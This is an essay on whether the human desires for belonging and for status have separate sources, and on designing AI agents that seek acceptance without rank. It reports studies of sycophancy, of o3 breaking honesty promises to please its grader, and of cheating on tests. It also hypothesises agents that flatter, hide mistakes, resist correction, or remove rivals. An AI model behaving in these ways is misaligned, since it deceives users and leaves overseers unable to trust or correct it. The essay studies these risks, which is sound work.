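- Switching on the "reunion" neurons also made isolated mice less sociable, as if they had already had enough company. Mice preferred the place where this happened.
- Switching off the reunion neurons did not make the mice more sociable, as one might have expected. The researchers suggest that they may have missed some of the neurons, or that the brain has other ways of registering that it has had enough company.

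Touch was the most important sense. Mice separated for three days by a perforated divider could hear and smell each other, but afterwards they were as eager for contact as mice that had lived alone. A drug that dulled touch made reunited mice take longer to have enough contact. Running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth made isolated mice less eager for company, while a bare tunnel had no effect. The soft cloth also reduced activity in more than 90% of the isolation neurons. But one of the two main strains showed no preference for the cloth tunnel, so touch may not be equally important to all mice.

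This is much stronger evidence for satiation than Baumeister and Leary had in people, because the researchers controlled how long each mouse was alone and manipulated the neurons directly. But the need they studied in mice is only a small part of what Baumeister and Leary meant by belonging. If touching the soft fabric of a cloth-lined tunnel partly satisfies that need, the circuit does not seem to register whether anyone cares about the mouse or admires it.

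The study doesn't show that the desire for company is separate from the desire for approval or rank, since it measured neither. Many of the experiments also used fewer than ten mice. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* points out that human loneliness is largely subjective, so it is hard to compare with isolation in animals. A student can feel lonely at a crowded party, for example, but mice presumably don't feel lonely when they have company.

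Other research suggests that even loneliness has several parts. Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016), in *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, found that activating a group of dopamine neurons in a different region made mice prefer company but avoid the place where this was done. Liu and colleagues produced some effects of isolation without the others. Stimulating one connection made mice avoid a place and stimulating another made them eat less, but neither made them more sociable. One mechanism can evidently have several effects that researchers can produce separately, so finding that two motives respond differently to an experiment does not prove that they have different sources.

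### What would count for or against the theory

Nobody has found the circuit for Approval Reward. Byrnes is confident about the two subsystems and the inborn detectors, but calls his examples of particular social instincts "much more new and speculative". The neurons that are supposed to distinguish friends from enemies are also hypothetical. He suggests tracing where the brainstem's face detector sends its output and testing those places one at a time. A complete map of the connections in a mouse's brain would make the search easier.

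If researchers found the circuit, they could see what happens when it is weak. On Byrnes's theory, people with a weak circuit should care less about others' happiness, about being liked and about being admired, but should still get lonely. He thinks sociopaths may be like this because they have low physiological arousal. If people have a separate mechanism for prestige, some should lose the desire to be admired but keep a normal desire to be liked. Psychologists could look for such people now, although a patient who had learned to expect no admiration might answer their questions the same way.

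Seeing how people respond to praise that doesn't raise their status would help distinguish Approval Reward from an innate desire for status. Byrnes mentions that people might become addicted to digital friends that flatter them. Someone who knows that a program flatters all its users has no reason to think its compliments raise her status. If she still craves them, she probably wants to feel approval more than she wants status. But she might just be lonely, so a fair comparison would need a program that was equally good company but never praised her.

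The evidence on relative respect is hard to explain with Byrnes's formula. The formula doesn't include how the chef feels about anyone else, so the trainee should enjoy the chef's smile just as much if the chef smiles at all the other trainees. But Anderson and Hildreth's students felt no better in groups where everyone had a high rating than in groups where everyone had a low one. The prospect of leading the group may explain that result. If the same result appeared in groups without a leader, Approval Reward could not fully explain the desire for status, and the wish to outrank others would have to come from learning or from another drive, such as envy.

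## Whether an artificial agent could seek acceptance without seeking rank

People can't choose their own drives, but an engineer who builds an artificial agent can choose what to reward. If the wish to outrank others comes from a separate drive, such as envy, the engineer could leave that drive out. The result might be an agent that wants people to welcome it and keep it, but doesn't mind who ranks above it. (To say that an agent wants or seeks something here means only that it acts so as to get it, and tries other methods when one fails. It may feel nothing.)

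There are practical reasons to want an agent that seeks acceptance without seeking rank. An agent that cared about its rank might undermine its rivals instead of working with them. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) adds that it might resist correction that threatened its standing. An agent that wanted to be accepted would seem to have a reason to behave well.

The proposal depends on three premises:

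1. The desires for acceptance and status have separate sources, so a designer can build in one without the other.
2. A designer can reward acceptance alone.
3. The trained agent will not learn to seek rank as a means to acceptance.

### Copying human motives

A designer who starts from scratch can reward an agent for anything a computer can measure, however the human brain works. Whether the need to belong and the desire for status have separate sources in humans matters mainly to a designer who wants to copy people.

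Byrnes hopes that something like human social drives could make a future AI kind and honest, but he would not copy all of them, and he lists status-seeking with teenage angst and bloodlust as things to avoid. On his theory, some drives are easy to omit. The drive to be feared has its own circuit, so a designer could leave it out. An agent that treated everyone as a friend would also lack spite, because it would never find anyone's misery rewarding.

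The wish for prestige is harder to remove, because it comes from the same Approval Reward as the wish to be liked, and an agent without that reward would have neither. An agent with the reward might still not care about rank, at least at first. Byrnes's formula doesn't include how people feel about anyone else, so the agent would want admiration without wanting more of it than others get.

Leaving out spite could also cause trouble. Byrnes thinks people recognize others' feelings by way of their own. If an agent did the same but never felt spite, it might not notice spite in people. He suggests that designers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find another way for the agent to recognize it.

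Suppose instead that Leary is right and people want status only because it helps them belong. A designer could then reward acceptance without creating a desire for status, as long as respect did not make the agent more accepted. This condition would be hard to meet with an assistant, because nearly all of its value to users is instrumental social value, which Leary considers the basis of status. The garage band would miss their bassist even though he plays badly, but few people would miss a translation program that translated badly. For users to keep an assistant, it has to be useful, and probably more useful than the alternatives.

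### What to reward

A designer also has to make acceptance measurable. A computer cannot directly observe how much a person values a relationship, so it has to rely on outward signs, and there are at least four candidates.

| Reward | What it leaves out | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Whether anyone likes the agent | The agent drags out conversations |
| Approval | Whether people have good reason to be pleased | It flatters people, hides mistakes and seeks out easy admirers |
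| Approval from a fixed group | Everyone outside the group | It flatters the group and neglects everyone else |
| Acceptance up to a cap | The value of helping anyone once it has enough | It stops trying, or collects spare admirers in case it loses some |

Company is the easiest to measure, but an agent rewarded for time spent with people would have a reason to prolong its interactions, for example by explaining long division as slowly as possible. It might also satisfy its drive for company without people, just as isolated mice became less eager for company after running through a tunnel lined with soft cloth. Byrnes sees no use for loneliness in making AI safe.

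Approval is closer to acceptance, but an agent can gain it by seeming good. A mistake that nobody discovers doesn't reduce approval, so a travel assistant that books the wrong train might keep the most approval by blaming the railway. If an agent can choose whom to work for, it may also look for people who are easy to please. For example, a program that reviews poems would get more approval from proud parents than from editors.

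Byrnes expects an agent to learn to come across as honest before it learns to be honest, because people react to how it comes across. It may get the approval it wants even when people aren't responding to honesty. He thinks this would probably produce an agent that has something like an ordinary desire for status and is happy to lie and cheat for approval. A sufficiently powerful one might even alter people's brains so that they could adore it more.

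Approval makes many people honest even when nobody is watching, but it may not do the same for an artificial agent. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* explains the difference with the example of a robot whose reward button someone secretly presses whenever it follows the rules. The robot would learn to want to be noticed following them. A person's brain, by contrast, can reward or punish thoughts, so people can be ashamed of a plan before they carry it out. Rewards in artificial agents almost always depend on behaviour and its results.

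Counting only a fixed group's approval would stop the agent from looking for easier admirers. A hospital, for example, could reward its scheduling agent only for the approval of 12 trustees. But the agent could still tell each trustee what they wanted to hear, and it would have no direct reason to care about the patients. It would also have to recognize which things are people whose feelings matter. Byrnes worries that an agent might be indifferent to people, or so concerned about teddy bears that it spent resources on them.

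If the reward for acceptance is capped, an agent that has reached the cap gains nothing by flattering people to win more admirers. However, it could have reached the cap by flattery, and it would then have no reason to help anyone else. The designer could add a separate reward for good work, but if that reward depended on doing better than other agents, it would bring back the desire for rank.

None of these rewards would make an agent care about anyone, though an agent with any of them might work hard to make people miss it.

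### Pride in place of approval

In 2026, Byrnes proposed relying less directly on approval. He distinguished two ways people come to take pride in something. A boy may take up birdwatching because an uncle he admires does it. Or he may already love birds, come to admire people who know a lot about them, and then take pride in being like those people. In the second case, the boy might be ashamed to report a false sighting even if nobody could check it.

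Byrnes thinks the second way is more promising for AI. He would start with an agent that dislikes being confused and enjoys understanding things, and hope that this grew into pride in honesty. The agent would study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it found, whether or not they wanted to hear it. He would still give it some reward for winning real people's approval, because it needs to care about sharing its findings with them.

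Byrnes has serious doubts about this plan. People may behave well partly because there is always some chance of being caught, but an extremely capable agent might know there was none. On the other hand, some people try to live up to what a fictional character would think of them, and nobody can deceive or manipulate a fictional character. He concludes that this kind of pride could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if designers get the setup right.

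The drives would also have to be balanced. An agent that cared only about people's happiness might drug everyone to make them happy. Pride and respect for social norms should work against that, but Byrnes doesn't know how strong each drive would have to be. No one yet knows how to program Approval Reward, either. Byrnes expects the plan to fail, and prefers it only because the others he can think of seem worse.

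Byrnes treats people who seem devoted to the truth as a model for an agent without a desire for status. One reader questioned this, because there are endless things to be curious about and people may choose between them by some unconscious calculation of status. Byrnes replied that people can care about the future and also enjoy working things out, and that they sometimes stand by their principles when everyone scorns them for it. This is a fair reply to the claim that such people want only status, but it doesn't show how they would behave if they had no desire for it.

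### Sycophancy and pleasing the grader

Companies already use human approval to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model first learns to predict text. People then compare its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind people prefer.

Models trained in this way are often sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. But the evidence that this training strengthens sycophancy is mostly observational, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), and it is often unclear which part of the process is responsible.

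In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of openly available models, including some trained only to predict text. They gave each version multiple-choice questions, first on their own and then with a claim such as "I think the answer is B." They measured how far the claim shifted the model's answer and, separately, how strongly the model had favored its original answer.

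Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to such claims, and they deferred more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. They had no training on approval, so this deference can't have come from it. Perhaps professors are usually right in the texts the models learned from.

The researchers also objected to the models' answers by saying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models trained only to predict text mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training gave way more often than the same model without it. When the user suggested a different answer, most of the further-trained models abandoned firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that these models were complying with the user instead of weighing evidence.

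Behaviour that wins approval could still be just a habit. A waiter who calls every order an excellent choice may have stopped caring whether the customers like him. One way to test whether a model is seeking approval is to give it different information about what wins approval and see whether its behaviour changes.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in its training. These versions had no safety training but had gone through reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

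The researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described the grader as rewarding finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty. They trained another copy on documents that described the reverse. They gave the two authorities opposite preferences because a model that learns only that the grader likes something may assume that users like it too, and do it for their sake.

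Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users and leadership on trivial questions of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Training made little difference when the documents set two other authorities against each other. Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

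These results are a problem for a designer who wants to reward approval from a fixed group, because the agent may learn to care about whatever produces its score instead of the people whose opinions the score is supposed to represent. The study covered only certain tasks, though, and a model that tries to satisfy its grader when writing code may not do so in ordinary conversation.

Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Their method can't tell these two motives apart. Psychologists have the same difficulty when they ask whether people want respect for its own sake.

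Training on approval has very little in common with a human need for acceptance, and the similarity is mostly in the resulting behavior. A rater judges an answer without forming any lasting bond, and no amount of approval counts as enough. After its release, a chatbot usually gets no further reward, whether or not its users love it.

Some of that behaviour probably comes from imitation. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* argues that language models act somewhat as if they had Approval Reward because they learn from people who have it. An agent trained mainly by reinforcement learning would lack Approval Reward unless programmers put it in. Some researchers expect language models' approval-like behaviour to break down as the models become more powerful, but Byrnes takes no side.

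Language models can also imitate the effects of exclusion. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), researchers ran a ball-tossing game with 20 simulated agents. Excluded agents got the ball only in the first two of 12 rounds. With one agent design, excluded agents scored lower than included ones on belonging, self-esteem, control and meaningful existence, much as people do. With two other designs, exclusion did not significantly increase negative emotions. The result depended on how the researchers built the agents, so it isn't evidence that language models in general need to belong.

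### Two assistants and ten users

An agent might learn to seek rank even if its designer managed to reward acceptance alone, because outranking others could be the best way to be accepted.

If ten users must each choose between two assistants, and each assistant's reward is the number of users it wins, the two rewards always add up to ten. Neither assistant can gain unless the other loses, so they would compete as hard as if they wanted to outrank each other. If the reward stopped increasing at three users, both assistants could earn the full reward.

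| Users of A | Users of B | Rewards without a cap | Rewards with a cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 and 5 | 3 and 3 |

With the cap, both assistants are fully satisfied at any split from 7–3 to 3–7. At 7–3, B has no reason to mind that A has more than twice as many users.

This works only if there are enough users for every assistant. If k assistants each want c users out of N, k × c must be no more than N. Ten users are enough for three assistants with a cap of three users each, but adding a fourth assistant would make them compete.

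The rivalry also depends on the rule that each user must choose one assistant. If people could use both, each could have all ten users, and the assistants would not need to compete even without a cap. A designer might therefore prevent some rivalry by changing the rules rather than the reward.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran an experiment much like the version without a cap. Language models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and 20 simulated people chose between two messages at a time. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages most of the audience preferred. Some models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

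The study used two models, Qwen and Llama, and five measures of harmful content. In nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, harmful content became more common after training, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. With the second kind of training, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Most rates of outright deception started low and stayed fairly low.

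El and Zou's results show that training a model to win over an audience can make it less honest. They don't show that rivalry caused the dishonesty, because a model rewarded for pleasing the audience with one message at a time might have become dishonest too. El and Zou also didn't test a capped reward.

### Whether a cap would last

An agent may not learn the cap. If an assistant rarely had more than three users during training, the goals "get three users" and "get as many users as possible" would nearly always have earned the same reward, and it could have learned either. In a well-known example that Højmark and colleagues cite, a program that was supposed to collect a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. Designers could reduce this risk by often giving the assistant more than three users during training, so that it learns the extra ones bring no reward.

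The problem is harder when the assistant can't be sure how many users will stay. Suppose the cap is still three, but each user might leave before the assistant receives its reward. If X is the number who stay, the expected reward is the average value of min(X, 3). The table assumes that users decide independently whether to stay.

| Users now | Expected reward if each has a 20% chance of leaving | Expected reward if each has a 50% chance of leaving |
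|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.40 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.79 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 2.94 | 2.28 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 2.53 |
| 7 | 2.99 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.93 |

Extra users are now valuable as insurance against others leaving. If the assistants have five users each and one takes a user from the other, its expected reward rises by about 0.05 when users are fairly loyal and 0.25 when they are not. An insecure assistant therefore has a reason to compete even though it wants only three users, much as people who fear rejection may want more friends than they have time to see. But the incentive is much weaker than it is without a cap, and it shrinks as the number of users grows.

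The calculation is too optimistic if users tend to leave together, for example because the rival has released a better version. Then having seven users is not much safer than having three. The best protection may be to get rid of the rival, and an assistant might try to do so even if it had no interest in rank.

A designer could remove the uncertainty by permanently guaranteeing each assistant three users, but then the assistant would have no reason to treat them well. Someone who is sure of her friends usually stays kind to them because she cares about them, and these rewards don't make an agent care about anyone.

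In a discussion with Byrnes, another reader defended a related idea from William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, which is to build AIs that are averse to risk. Such an AI would accept a modest but reliable payment instead of gambling on seizing power. A capped reward has a similar effect, because an assistant with three certain users gains nothing by gambling on ten. The reader conceded to Byrnes that the plan would fail if even AIs trusted to act alone could not protect people from other dangerous AIs, but didn't expect that to happen. Byrnes then objected that people can make such offers only while they control the resources that the AI wants. Risk aversion would not stop an AI that could take those resources without risk.

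### Rank among language models

Experiments on rank among today's models mostly test how they behave when someone else sets up a hierarchy or a contest. Barkett had pairs of models rate how positive a film review was, see each other's ratings, and then revise their own. In some pairs, both models were copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. When the instructions described one copy as a senior expert and the other as a junior trainee, the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. When the instructions described them as equals, the two copies did so in 44% and 42% of trials.

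The instructions also said whose judgement should carry more weight, and Barkett concludes that the models were mainly following them, though the result looks like a status hierarchy. In a pilot study that gave the models only descriptions of credentials and expertise, the difference was just 6 percentage points and not statistically significant. None of the models had a chance to seek a higher position, so the experiment can't show whether they would.

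In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a more relevant choice. In one version of the game, a model could take 5 points while its peer got 7, or take 4 while its peer got 1. The first option gives the model more points, while the second puts it ahead of its peer. Some models gave up points to reduce a peer's advantage, while others took as many points as they could.

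When the researchers asked the models directly, the models mostly denied caring about staying ahead. But the game may have encouraged competition, since the instructions described an evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), models debating each other hardly competed until the instructions made the debate a competition. They then boasted more and became more aggressive and inflammatory. Models evidently can compete for rank, but these experiments are weak evidence that they seek it unprompted.

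Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, seems to offer a more natural test. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied about 148,000 agents during the site's first month. They report that agents posted more after their most popular post, especially agents with high karma, the site's measure of reputation. They interpret this as a response to social rewards.

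A simpler explanation is that popular posts may have tended to come early in the month, so that most of an agent's other posts would come later whether or not popularity encouraged the agent. About a third of all the posts appeared on 9 February, when agents flooded the site with messages for trading a digital token.

The agents also showed little interest in lasting relationships. Only 2.9% of commenting was mutual, and nearly two-thirds of posts received no comments. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may be largely a shallow imitation of human social media, although agents could also be social in ways that look very different from ours.

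Yet Moltbook does have a hierarchy. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found that a small minority of agents had most of the followers, and that agents with more karma tended to have more followers (a correlation of 0.43). This could happen without any agent wanting to be popular. If agents tend to follow accounts that are already well known, a small early lead will grow. So even if a designer removed all desire for rank, a few agents could still end up with most of the influence.
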